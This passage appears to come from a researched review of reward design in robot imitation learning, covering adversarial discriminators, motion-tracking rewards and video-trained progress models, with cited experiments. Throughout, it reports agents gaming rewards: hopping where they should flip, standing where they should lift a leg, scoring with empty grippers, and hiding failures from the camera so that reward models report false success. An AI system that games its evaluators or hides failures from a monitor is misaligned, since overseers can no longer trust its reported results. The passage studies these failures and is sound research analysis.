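The discriminator memorised where the blocks were at the start of all 100 demonstrations, so it could recognise a demonstration by the layout of the table, whatever the arm was doing. When Żołna and colleagues started the agent's training attempts from the same layouts, the layouts no longer distinguished demonstrations from attempts, and the agent learned much better. They also tested the discriminator on 25 new demonstrations. It gave the original demonstrations scores close to 1 and the new ones scores below 0.5, as if the agent had produced the new ones.

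Their method, Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning (TRAIL), trains the discriminator to ignore such cues. It takes the first ten frames of each demonstration and of each attempt by the agent. The arm has hardly done anything yet, so whatever distinguishes the two sets should be irrelevant to the task. If G measures how well the discriminator separates agent from demonstrator, TRAIL maximises

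G(all frames) − 1[accuracy on early frames ≥ ½] · G(early frames)

The second term penalises the discriminator for telling the early frames apart, and drops to zero once its accuracy on them falls below one half. This method requires images that contain no task behaviour, but not a list of the irrelevant details in advance. Frames from an arm moving at random, recorded in both settings, worked about as well as early frames.

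Żołna and colleagues report scores instead of success rates. An agent gets one point for each step in which the block is lifted, up to 200 per attempt. These are the approximate best scores from the first 12 hours of training:

| Task | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the block | 165 | 155 |
| Lift it with two extra blocks on the table | 30 | 180 |
| Same, without random distortion of the images | 5 | 10 |

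Both versions restart attempts early when the discriminator's score stays high, so the columns differ only in the constraint. The constraint made little difference without the extra blocks but a huge difference with them. The last row shows that it wasn't enough alone, because the discriminator also needed images with random changes such as to brightness, contrast and cropping.

The reward in these experiments was of little use, but the agent didn't game it. The agent couldn't choose where the extra blocks started, and a discriminator with perfect accuracy gives every moment of the agent's behaviour a low score. To see how bad such a reward can be, Żołna and colleagues trained agents on one that was always 1 for the demonstrator's frames and 0 for the agent's. These agents still reached about half of TRAIL's score on the plain lifting task, probably because they also learned from stored demonstrations,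 which carried the reward of 1. They learned almost nothing when the extra blocks were present.

Whether an irrelevant cue leads to gaming therefore depends partly on whether the agent can control it. For example, Wiliński and colleagues' language model made its answers longer, but a robot can't change the colour of its gripper.

### Whether current methods still have these problems

Researchers haven't settled on a formula for the reward. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, still lists the way GAIL computes its reward as a problem. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a search for better formulas that uses a language model to combine old ones into new candidates. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) still uses −log(1 − D), adding it to a task reward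 so that a music model earns less reward for unrealistic chords. One value of D covers a whole chord sequence, so the model can't collect the reward again at every step. But retraining the discriminator alongside the model made learning less stable, and the method needs a special schedule for the updates.

Discriminators can still fail to provide a useful reward. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) tried GAIL on Klask, a table game in which two players move magnetic pegs to knock a ball into each other's goal. The agent mostly drifted passively towards the centre of the board, even though the discriminator was right only 55–60% of the time. Accuracy that close to the 50% expected from guessing would normally suggest good imitation.

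When Sohm and colleagues varied only the distance between peg and ball, the discriminator consistently scored the peg better when it was closer to the ball, which is sensible. But its output D only ranged from 0.50 to 0.52, so the agent had little to gain by approaching the ball. They suspect that the discriminator may have relied on speed instead, because the agent's commands were up to five times as fast as the expert's. This is hard to reconcile with the discriminator's low accuracy, because the agent used its maximum speed in 99.65% of steps, and speed alone should therefore have distinguished the agent from the expert almost perfectly.

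Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, had more success with a robot policy that puts objects on a plate. Their demonstrator was another policy, which completed the task in 93.8% of attempts. In an early version, the discriminator received the robot's joint positions and actions, and its accuracy approached 99.8% within a few steps. The agent's success rate went from 26.2% before training to 25.4% after. Making the discriminator less accurate didn't help, and neither did removing the actions from its input.

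They then raised the agent's learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the policy. With the same discriminator design, success rose to 68.8%, and to 76.6% after further training with more updates per batch. The runs differed in other ways too, but they suggest that when a very accurate discriminator appears alongside a poor agent, the reward may not be at fault, because the agent may just be learning too slowly.

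The successful discriminator received only eight joint positions and no information about the object. The agent could therefore have earned as much reward with an empty gripper as with a full one, yet its success rate nearly tripled. One possible reason is that the agent could already do the task about a quarter of the time, and its successful attempts may have looked more like the demonstrator's than its failures did. Training would then favour success even though the reward didn't measure it.

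These success rates count any attempt in which the object was on the plate at some point. It was still there at the end in only 58.6% of attempts. In one recorded attempt, an earlier version of the agent put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away. The discriminator scores one pose at a time, so it can't distinguish putting an object down from taking it back. But the agent may have learned to remove objects by imitating the demonstrator, rather than by gaming the reward. The object was on the plate at some point in 93.8% of the demonstrator's attempts and at the end in only 77.3%.

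## Experiments and reports on motion-tracking rewards

The designers of a tracking reward decide in advance which differences between agent and demonstrator matter, rather than having a discriminator learn them. They choose how to combine errors across joints and over time, and which reference motion the agent should follow. Either choice can let a failed attempt score as well as a good one.

### DeepMimic's reward

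In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to walk, kick and flip by tracking short clips of recorded or hand-animated motion. The reward at each step is a weighted sum of four terms.

The last column of the table shows the value of each term for an invented failure. For 30% of a clip, the reference motion is a one-legged stance, but the character keeps both feet on the floor. Its hip is off by 59° (1.03 radians), its foot is 30 cm too low, and everything else matches.

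| Term | Weight | Formula | Value during the missed lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 0.65 | exp(−2 × sum of squared errors, in radians) | 0.12 |
| Joint speeds | 0.10 | exp(−0.1 × sum of squared errors, in radians per second) | 1 |
| Positions of hands and feet | 0.15 | exp(−40 × sum of squared distances, in metres) | 0.03 |
| Centre of mass | 0.10 | exp(−10 × squared distance, in metres) | 1 |

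The weighted sum is 0.28 during the missed lift and 1 the rest of the time, so the average over the clip is 0.78. A character that lifted its leg would earn close to 1, so the real movement still earns more. But nobody could tell from the 0.78 alone that the character had failed. On the same 0-to-1 scale, the finished policies of Peng and colleagues averaged 0.985 for walking, 0.729 for a backflip and 0.485 for a front flip.

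When the task requires more than copying a movement, Peng and colleagues add a second, hand-written reward. For a kick at a target, this reward is exp(−4d²), where d is the distance in metres between the foot and the target. It becomes 1 once the foot has come within 20 cm of the target. A kick that copies the reference perfectly but misses the target therefore loses reward.

### Hopping instead of flipping

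DeepMimic also relies on two training rules. Each attempt starts at a random moment in the clip, with the character already in the matching pose. The attempt ends as soon as the torso or head touches the ground, and the character earns no further reward.

Robohub's *Towards a virtual stuntman* reports that the character didn't learn to backflip when every attempt began at the start of the clip instead of at a random point. The policy "just cheats by hopping backwards".

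Peng and colleagues explain why a fixed start causes trouble. A jump only brings a high return if the character can land it, and at first it can't, so jumping makes the return worse. Here is an example with invented rewards. The backflip clip lasts 1.75 seconds, and the policy chooses 30 actions per second, which gives about 52 steps:

| Behaviour | Reward per step | Steps before the attempt ends | Total |
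|---|---|---|---|
| Hop backwards | 0.40 | 52 | 21 |
| Try to flip and land on the head | 0.80 | 20 | 16 |
| Flip and land | 0.73 | 52 | 38 |

The hop scores higher than a failed flip, so training favours it until the character happens to land a flip. If the real rewards looked like this, the hop would be a poor solution on which training got stuck rather than gaming in the strict sense, because a landed flip earns far more. With random starts, some attempts begin upside down in mid-air, so the character can practise landing before it can jump, and it learns early that these poses bring high rewards.

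Ending attempts after a fall solves a different problem. Without this rule, the character spends most of early training struggling on the ground, and the policy learns from that instead of from the skill. Peng and colleagues found that imitation of difficult motions often failed with the usual fixed starting state and fixed-length attempts. However, the rule only detects falls, so an attempt continues if the character hops backwards and stays on its feet.

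### Averaging over body parts

Liao and colleagues use a newer version of this reward in *BeyondMimic*:

r = r_position + r_orientation + r_speed + r_rotation − λ₁ · limits − λ₂ · jerkiness − λ₃ · collisions

The four tracking terms have the form exp(−e² / σ²), as before. The penalties apply when joints approach their limits, when successive actions differ too much, and when parts of the robot other than its hands and feet hit one another.

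DeepMimic adds up the errors, so one bad joint can bring a whole term close to zero, whereas BeyondMimic averages them. *RedirectMimic* (Wang and Shi, 2026) uses BeyondMimic's type of reward with 14 body parts. If one foot is 30 cm too low, the other 13 parts are in the right place, and σ is 30 cm (an invented value), the mean squared error is 0.09 / 14 = 0.0064 m² and the position term is exp(−1/14) = 0.93. In DeepMimic, the same error reduces the term for hands and feet to 0.03.

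As another safeguard, BeyondMimic ends an attempt when the height of a hand or foot differs too much from the reference. If the limit is below 30 cm, this rule would stop the attempt with the low foot, even though the position term barely changes. It is stricter than DeepMimic's rule, which would let a character with both feet on the floor continue.

BeyondMimic shifts the reference motion horizontally with the robot, so drifting from the recorded path lowers the reward only slightly unless designers add a term that penalises it. Liao and colleagues chose this design because robots inevitably drift and they wanted to preserve the style of the movement. This is reasonable for a dance, but if the recorded person was reaching for a box, a robot that had drifted half a metre could copy the reaching motion correctly and still miss the box.

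Averaging over time is also a problem with long references. Liao and colleagues train on recordings about three minutes long, in which a cartwheel takes only a few seconds. They therefore start more attempts in the parts where the robot often fails. Without this change, policies for three long recordings still couldn't complete them after 30,000 rounds of training, with one failing at a cartwheel, another at a spinning jump and the third at a balance. With it, all three succeeded within 10,000 rounds.

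### A leg that stayed on the ground

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) reports a case in which averaging hid a failure. A simulated humanoid, 1.91 m tall, was learning to lift one leg. Its training used a tracking reward and a curriculum that raised the height of the lift in the reference motion whenever the tracking error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians.

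The mean error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians, or about 4°. But the hip of the leg that should have been rising missed its target by 59°, and both feet stayed on the ground. Requiring the robot not to fall didn't help, because it is least likely to fall when standing on both feet.

To see how this is possible, suppose that one of n joints misses by e for a fraction ρ of the motion, and that every other error is at most ε. The mean error ē then satisfies

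ē ≤ ρe / n + ε

If the program accepts any mean error below τ, it accepts every miss smaller than

e = n(τ − ε) / ρ

Bora takes n = 10, τ = 0.25 and ρ ≈ 0.3. If all other errors are zero, the program accepts any hip error below 10 × 0.25 / 0.3 = 8.3 radians, which is more than a full turn. If the other errors are as large as 0.04 radians, the limit is still 7 radians. No hip can be that far off, so this check can't reject any failure of a single joint.

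The actual miss of 1.03 radians adds only 0.3 × 1.03 / 10 = 0.031 radians to the mean, about the same as a constant 1.8° error in all ten joints. A stricter threshold of 0.05 would have rejected this policy, but the margin would have been small, since a robot that lifted its leg perfectly and made the same minor errors elsewhere would have averaged about 0.03 to 0.04.

One clue was that the curriculum program raised the reference seven times, always about as soon as its rules allowed, and its check passed every time. Bora points out that a check that always passes gives no information about whether the robot has learned the skill.

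The averaged error determined when the task got harder, while the robot learned from a separate tracking reward. Bora doesn't report how much of that reward the robot earned with both feet down, compared with a real lift. So the case shows that a measure of resemblance can miss a complete failure, but not that the failure earned as much reward as success. The case also comes from a preprint by an independent author, who trained one simulated robot in successive stages from a single random seed. The bound follows from arithmetic, so these limitations don't affect it.

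### Errors that stop counting

An average can also mislead because of which moments it includes. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) introduces GenMimic, a policy that makes a humanoid robot imitate people in AI-generated videos. The researchers tested GenMimic and two earlier policies, GMT and TWIST, in simulation on 428 such videos. An attempt succeeded if the robot didn't fall and stayed within 50 cm of its reference position.

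The usual measure of tracking error stops when an attempt fails, so a robot that falls after one second adds only that second to the average. The researchers therefore also measured the error over the whole motion, whatever happened to the robot:

| Policy | Success rate | Position error until failure | Position error over the whole motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMT | 4.3% | 23.8 cm | 132.3 cm |
| TWIST | 7.5% | 24.2 cm | 98.1 cm |
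| GenMimic | 29.8% | 24.5 cm | 62.5 cm |

By the usual measure, the policy that failed most often was the most accurate. (The comparison isn't a clean test of the training methods, because the researchers used published versions of GMT and TWIST, and TWIST had learned from other data.)

GenMimic's own reward also averages over body parts, but with unequal weights:

r = exp(−Σ w_j d_j² / σ²)

Here d_j is the position error of body part j, and the weights w_j add up to 1. The researchers gave more weight to the ends of the limbs and less to the lower body, whose position is often wrong in generated videos. For a version of the policy that receives complete information from the simulator, these weights raised the success rate from 50.0% to 97.7% on recorded human motion and from 40.0% to 77.4% on the generated videos. When the policy set the weights itself, the rates were 67.6% and 62.0%.

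The researchers also tested the motions on a real robot, a Unitree G1, and judged by eye whether each one resembled the video. Arm gestures on the spot always succeeded. Motions that combined a step with a gesture succeeded only about 40% of the time, and the one that required raising a leg never did. The robot usually got the arms right but often failed to step or lift its leg. The researchers suspect that the reference motions were inaccurate or physically impossible. The reward's low weight on the lower body could also have contributed, because it reduces the penalty for leaving a leg where it is.

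### References the body cannot follow

A body can stand still on one foot only if its centre of mass is above that foot. Bora wrote the leg-lift references by hand, and every joint in them stayed within its limits. But in the lifted pose, the centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot that copied the pose exactly would fall over.

Falling brings a large penalty, so the best policy under such a reward is the one that stays closest to the reference without letting the robot fall. Which policy is closest depends on how the reward measures error. Standing on both feet matches the reference at most joints most of the time, and the formula doesn't require the robot to lift the same foot as the reference. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting states and the amount of exploration. Each affected the quantity it targeted, but none got the robot to stand on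 one leg.

This resembles Christiano's block-stacking robot, and Bora used a similar remedy, changing the demonstration. Tilting the supporting leg by one degree moves the centre of mass by about 0.95 cm, so closing the gap takes about 22°. Bora used 20°, which left an offset of 2 cm.

Bora also changed the policy's role. Instead of having to discover the leg lift through rewards, the policy only adds corrections to it:

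target angle = default angle + 0.5 × policy output + reference offset

If the policy outputs zero, the robot plays back the repaired reference. Playback alone kept the foot off the ground for the whole motion. A policy that had to discover the tilt from the reward moved the supporting leg by only 1° to 3° instead of 20°, even though it had an exact target and a reward for matching it.

### Sliding feet and invisible chairs

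In simulated motion, feet can also slide or sink into the floor, limbs can tremble, and characters can sit in midair. The agent may have developed these faults on its own, copied them from the reference, or relied on help its designers allowed. Playing the reference back without physics shows whether it already contained the fault. If the agent has help that a real body wouldn't have, turning it off shows whether the motion depends on it.

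Many faults are already in the reference motion. A robot has different proportions from a person, so researchers have to convert human motion to the robot's body, which they call retargeting. *PHUMA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared several retargeting methods for the G1. The table gives the percentage of frames that pass each test. A foot in contact with the ground fails if it is more than 1 cm too high or too low, or if it slides at 10 cm per second or more.

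| Retargeting method | Pose close to the human's | No floating | No sinking | No sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse kinematics | 27.6 | 55.6 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| GMR | 56.3 | 14.7 | 100.0 | 67.7 |
| SINK | 94.8 | 96.4 | 14.9 | 55.4 |
| PhySINK | 94.8 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 89.7 |

SINK adjusts the human body to the robot's proportions, then matches the pose. It follows the person very closely, but the feet sink into the ground in about 85% of frames. GMR prevents sinking by aligning the whole motion with its lowest point of contact, which leaves the feet floating elsewhere in the motion. PhySINK, the method Lee and colleagues propose, adds penalties for excessive joint angles and speeds, wrong foot height and sliding. It still follows the person closely and removes most of the faults, so close matching and physical realism didn't conflict much here.

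Lee and colleagues also measured how much flawed references affect training. They started with 231 hours of motion, mostly reconstructed from internet videos, and cut it to 62 hours by removing clips with jerky movement, missing ground contact or a centre of mass far outside the feet. Policies trained on the smaller set tracked 87.0% of test motions, compared with 50.6% for policies trained on the full set. The test motions had passed similar filters, which may have favoured the smaller set. But success also rose, from 39.1% to 79.6%, on 504 videos that the researchers recorded themselves.

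These results show that agents fail more often with flawed references, but not that they earn high rewards for the wrong motion. Lee and colleagues also defined success more strictly than usual, limiting deviation from the reference to 15 cm instead of 50 cm. Under the 50 cm limit, a robot that should lift its foot 30 cm could stand still and count as successful.

Some of the discarded clips show people sitting on chairs that don't exist in the simulator. Other researchers have kept such motions and given the character external help. *Skeleton2Humanoid* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2022) describes residual forces, which push a simulated body from outside. The policy chooses these forces at every step, along with the joint movements. They let a character hold a sitting pose without a chair and match its reference well. The agent chose to use the forces, but it could do so only because its designers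 had made them available.

According to Li and colleagues, large residual forces lead to unnatural or overly energetic movements, while policies without them learn slowly and imitate poorly. They compromised by reducing the maximum force during training. The maximum stays at 220 for the first 100 rounds, then falls by 0.1 per round until round 1,300. This schedule reduced the average joint error from 29.95 to 27.63 mm. But the final limit is 220 − 0.1 × 1,200 = 100, so the finished policy could still use almost half of the original maximum force. Its low tracking error therefore doesn't prove that the body could perform the motions without residual forces.

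Li and colleagues also measured how often feet sank into the ground in reference motions from a network that fills gaps between recorded poses. For gaps of 30 frames, the rate fell from 11.3% in the converted references to 0.8% after a simulated body had imitated them. A measure of the distance from the original recording rose from 1.16 to 1.27. The body departed from its reference partly because the simulator didn't let it sink as deep, so in this case matching the reference less closely went with better motion.

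Designers can also make the simulated world too easy. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *InterReal*, object that animation systems often use idealised physics, such as very light objects, and model contact crudely. A character may then lift a box in a way that a real robot can't. It hasn't exploited a bug, because its designers set the weight of the box. If it instead learned to wedge the box between two overlapping hands because the simulator handles overlap badly, that would be its own invention. (The wedged box is a hypothetical example.)

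Jitter and sliding can come from the agent as well. Liao and colleagues penalise abrupt changes of action for this reason, and GenMimic's reward penalises slipping feet. Bora found a case in which the random variation used for exploration produced an apparent success. During training, the foot seemed to reach 61–69% of its target height, but without the random variation, the policy didn't lift the foot at all. Large random ankle movements had been tipping the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass while it was still carrying weight.

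### How well the remedies work

Bora addresses the hidden leg-lift failure by checking the largest error instead of the average, and only for the joints that the motion moves. The robot must also lift its foot high enough and keep the contact force below 1 newton for long enough. Averaging can therefore no longer hide a 59° error, and tipping the foot onto its toe no longer counts as a lift. The argument for this check relies more on mathematics than on a comparison of trained robots, but rewarding the right contacts did lead to far more successful grasps in *PhysHOI*.

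A contact check can also be too strict. Bora at one point required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the lifting phase, but in the reference it was in the air for only about 30% at half height, so even perfect tracking would have failed the check. Bora therefore recommends playing back the reference first and setting the threshold no higher than the value measured there.

Limits on how far a body part may stray from the reference have a similar weakness. They miss the failure when too loose and end attempts before the agent can learn when too tight. Smoothness penalties can reduce trembling, but a robot that stands still is also perfectly smooth, so they can't be used to tell whether it did the task. Liao and colleagues use only three penalties because more could make tracking worse.

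It might seem simpler to remove a troublesome body part from the reward, but this doesn't determine what the agent does with it. Bora removed the penalty on a robot's waist joint while training it to walk on rough ground. The waist then stayed twisted at its 45° limit the entire time, while the robot's total reward was higher than that of the corrected version and it fell less often. (This was a hand-written walking reward, but tracking rewards can leave out joints in the same way.)

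In a related experiment, Wang and Shi tried to stop a simulated G1 robot from raising its arm overhead, even when the reference motion included this. An attempt counted as a failure if the wrist was more than 20 cm above the shoulder for at least 0.06 seconds during the relevant part of the motion.

| Training | Arm still went overhead |
|---|---|
| Original tracking policy | 73.7% |
| Arm left out of the tracking reward | 58.9% |
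| Reward for moving the arm away from the reference | 32.8% |
| Tracking of an edited reference with the arm lowered | 2.7% |

Replacing the old target with a specific alternative worked much better than removing it. Wang and Shi also show why the threshold alone isn't a sufficient test. In one example, of a person drinking from a cup, the policy trained without a target for the arm stayed within the threshold, but the hand remained close to its original position. This attempt therefore counts the same as one in which the arm came down as intended.

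Better references have the strongest measured effects, as in Lee and colleagues' filtering experiment. On a real G1, policies trained on their data also had 16.3% lower tracking error than policies trained on AMASS, a standard collection of motion recordings. For tasks with objects, Liang and colleagues run each reference through a simulator to correct collisions and penetration, and add a reward for keeping the right distances between the robot's body and points on the object. A policy can still game the reward when the robot is able to follow the reference, as in the case of the empty gripper.

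People write most of these remedies by hand, even when the target motion comes from a recording. They choose, for example, the contact force that counts as zero and the criteria for discarding a clip. Only four of the 16 terms in GenMimic's reward compare the robot with the reference. The other 12 include penalties for falling, slipping feet and excessive joint angles, and a reward for staying upright long enough to continue.

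## Tests of progress models trained on demonstration videos

A progress model learns from many videos, whereas a tracking reward follows a single reference motion. In principle, a progress model can therefore reward an agent for shelving the cup by a route nobody recorded. But almost all of the videos end in success and an untrained agent mostly fails, so the model has to score behaviour unlike anything in its training videos.

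### Labels taken from the clock

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, give frame t of T in a successful video the usual label, t/T. Their model, Robometer, starts from a general network for images and text. It receives a written instruction and a video, and learns to predict the label of each frame. Here are some labels for an invented recording of the cup task with 100 frames:

| Frame | What it shows | Label |
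|---|---|---|
| 20 | The gripper closes on the cup | 0.20 |
| 60 | The arm carries the cup | 0.60 |
| 97 | The gripper holds the cup just above the shelf | 0.97 |
| 100 | The cup stands on the shelf | 1.00 |

A network can fit these labels using only the position of the arm, because in a successful recording the cup is always where the arm has taken it. Such a network would give 0.97 to an empty gripper above the shelf. A network that also uses the cup's position still learns little about how an attempt ends, because the last two labels differ by only 0.03. If its estimates are typically off by 0.05, it can't reliably distinguish a near miss from a success.

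Labels based on elapsed time are also sometimes wrong. If the demonstrator hesitates for ten frames, the label rises by 0.10 even though the task has not progressed. Some operators keep recording after they have finished, so Liang and colleagues checked ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended.

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, use the clock for real videos, but in simulation they can measure distances. There they calculate

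y = (1 − β) · (distance from gripper to object) + β · (distance from object to goal)

with β tuned for each task, and turn a smaller y into a higher label. Their progress model therefore learns partly from a hand-written formula, which gives partial credit for bringing the gripper close to the object. As published, the formula also rescales each video separately, so that its smallest y becomes full progress. Taken literally, this would give the best moment of a failed attempt the top label. The range may really come from the original demonstration, which would avoid the problem.

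### Turning successes into failures

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, train a model that watches a whole attempt and gives it one score, from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion. Most of their videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot demonstrations, and all of those deserve a 5. A model trained on them alone could get every label right by always answering 5. Researchers therefore make failures out of the successes:

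| Change to a successful recording | Example for the cup | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| End it early | The arm stops halfway to the shelf | Lower final score |
| Play part of it backwards | The cup travels back to the table | Progress falls |
| Pair it with a different instruction | "Put the cup in the sink" | Little or no progress |

Lee and colleagues shorten videos and swap instructions. For example, they give partial credit when a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is paired with the instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot did move the pepper. Liang and colleagues swap instructions and play segments backwards. Every frame in these videos still shows a competent demonstrator, so none shows an arm making the right movement with an empty gripper.

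That requires real failures, or at least simulated ones. Liang and colleagues add recorded failures from robot policies. Schroeder and colleagues insert random actions into simulated demonstrations and simulate the results, such as an object slipping out after a good grasp. They spread these failures evenly over the stages of each task, so that late mistakes are as common as early ones.

### How well the models judge recorded attempts

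Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot, and people checked every label. Of these, 1,000 recordings come from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies, so they include unstaged failures. The rest are demonstrations, some of them shortened or paired with a different instruction. The table gives the average error for some of the models, in levels of the five-level score. The overall figure is an average across the data sources.

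| Model | Overall | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The larger RoboReward model is Qwen3-VL trained further on robot videos. This training reduced its error by 25% overall but by only 9% on RoboArena. Its scores are still off by two thirds of a level on average.

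An average error also doesn't show whether the model's scores are too high or too low. Scoring a near miss as perfect counts the same as scoring a perfect attempt as a near miss, but only the first error produces a false positive reward that an agent can exploit.

To find out how much the manufactured failures contribute, Lee and colleagues trained the smaller model without some of them:

| Training data | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
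|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No shortened videos or swapped instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on manufactured failures made a large difference to the overall error but almost none to the error on RoboArena. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures, which all come from one type of robot, are too narrow, and that the manufactured ones prepare the model for other robots. This may be right, but the benchmark can't confirm it, because it contains only successes and manufactured failures for the other robots. All three versions of the model had also trained on more than 7,000 RoboArena recordings, so they already had real failures to learn from.

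Liang and colleagues use failures differently. Their model learns to pick the success when given a success and a failure at the same task, while also learning the usual time-based progress labels from demonstrations. Nobody labels how far the failed attempts got, so they affect the progress estimate only through the parts of the network that both predictions share.

They tested the resulting model on 976 new recordings from three institutions, using three measures. The first is the correlation between estimated progress and frame number in successful videos. The second, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs of attempts at the same task that the model ranks correctly, minus the share it ranks wrongly. The third is the average difference in final reward between successes and failures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

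| Training | Correlation with frame number | Kendall's τ | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Comparisons added, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.31 means the model ranks about 66% of pairs correctly, and 0.64 means 82%. (The paper's text gives 0.66 for the full model instead of 0.64.) RoboReward's two versions reached 0.50 and 0.47.

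The correlation hardly moved, while the ranking improved greatly. A stopwatch would correlate perfectly with frame number, so this popular test reveals very little about failures. Liang and colleagues found the same when they trained Qwen3-VL on about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections. Its correlation reached 0.73, higher than the 0.65 of a Robometer model without that extra training. But its scores for successes ended only 0.008 above its scores for failures, compared with a margin of 0.141 for Robometer. Fei and colleagues' ImageBind reward also fits this pattern, since it followed frame order closely but still levelled off in training.

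Some errors closely resemble the empty-gripper example. In one recording, a robot carries a marker to a pen holder and drops it. Robometer's estimate falls sharply at that point, while RoboReward's stays high. When Liang and colleagues used RoboReward to train a robot, the model often gave full marks for an unrelated task, such as picking up the wrong object. The attempt then ended early as a supposed success, and training reinforced the mistake.

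In a final test, models had to detect failures in 100 recordings from a robot arm, 70 of which showed failures. Robometer had an average F1 of 0.81 across the seven tasks, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. Robometer's score is less impressive than it sounds because most of the recordings showed failures. If F1 refers to failures, a detector that called every attempt a failure would have an F1 of 0.82 over all the recordings, with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1.

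### Why good scores on recordings aren't enough

Accuracy on recordings does predict something about training. Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks with several versions of a progress model, and the correlation between the model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the policy's performance was 0.83. They then improved a real robot's policy with different rewards and tested it 20 times on each task:

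| Reward | Moves the toy monkey onto the towel | Opens the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person's verdict | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

In a similar test by Liang and colleagues, Robometer raised success from 20% to 85% on a simple task and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task. With RoboReward, success was 55% on the simple task and 20% on the two-stage task.

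However, all these robots started from policies that already succeeded occasionally, and training lasted only 6,000 steps in one study and 10,000 in the other. The agents may have stayed fairly close to ordinary behaviour, where Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem offers the most protection. A longer search can find errors that hardly show up in a test. Suppose a model's only error is to reward failed attempts in which the gripper hides the cup from the camera, and these initially make up 1% of failures. A test with 300 failures would typically contain about three such cases, and has about a 5% chance of containing none. An agent that fails 10,000 times in training would receive about 100 false rewards, each encouraging it to hide the cup. If it learned to do so every time, the model would reward all of its failures.

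A benchmark can also test a model on videos unlike those it will score when used to train agents. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* used RoboReward to train agents in Meta-World and got no consistent success. Rescaling the scores didn't help, and neither did counting 4 and 5 as success and everything else as failure. The researchers suspect that what RoboReward learned from real robots doesn't transfer well to simulation.

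### Perceived and true success

The test of SOLE-R1 was harsher because its agents started with random actions and received no reward other than the model's progress estimates. At each step, the model compares the latest images with earlier ones, briefly explains in writing what has changed, and estimates progress on a scale from −100 to 100. Schroeder and colleagues tested it on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot, with three training runs per simulated task and one per real task. They recorded true success separately.

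| Reward model | Tasks on which the agent reached 50% success |
|---|---|
| SOLE-R1 | 24 |
| GPT-5 | 7 |
| Gemini | 5 |

The tests also covered seven specialised reward models, including RoboReward and Robometer. Outside Meta-World, success was close to zero with all seven. In Meta-World, success exceeded 40% on four tasks with RoboReward, Robometer and an earlier model called ReWiND.

Low success can mean either that an agent gamed its reward or that it never learned. To distinguish the two, Schroeder and colleagues compared true success with perceived success, which is the highest progress estimate in each attempt, averaged over attempts. When training failed with GPT-5 or Gemini, perceived success was often high while true success stayed near zero, which is gaming. When training failed with SOLE-R1, both were usually low.

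A hand review of 100 attempts suggests why. The table gives the main cause of each failure:

| Cause | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Gives credit because the scene looks nearly finished | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Misses a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Can't tell what state the object is in | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
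| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The general models mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for one grasping it. Agents learned to arrange the scene to cause these errors. SOLE-R1 more often failed to detect real progress, and when it overestimated progress, its estimates usually stayed moderate.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are general models that received an instruction and images but no training on demonstrations for this purpose. Their failures show that agents can game a model's judgement of progress, but not that demonstration training causes the problem. (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is harder to classify, because it did have training on robot data.)

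In the more relevant experiment, Schroeder and colleagues removed the simulated attempts with random mistakes from SOLE-R1's training data and kept the expert videos, including versions with segments played backwards. Gaming increased substantially, with agents hovering near objects, lining them up without finishing, or hiding the failure from the camera. So the backwards videos were no substitute for examples of actual mistakes, even though they taught the model that progress can fall. Gaming also increased without the general training in spatial reasoning, while removing the written explanations mostly made the reward too flat to learn from.

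Schroeder and colleagues built SOLE-R1 and also chose how to run the models it was compared with. They tried several prompts for GPT-5 and Gemini on ten simple tasks, but the best one, which they kept, used only one outside camera and two moments. SOLE-R1 also received the first moment and the view from the wrist. RoboReward, Robometer and SOLE-R1 each did best in the paper that introduced them, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

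Perceived success depended on the highest estimate in an attempt, so one frame scored too high could make a noisy model look badly gamed. An attempt counted as a true success if the agent met the condition at any moment, even if it then immediately dropped the object.

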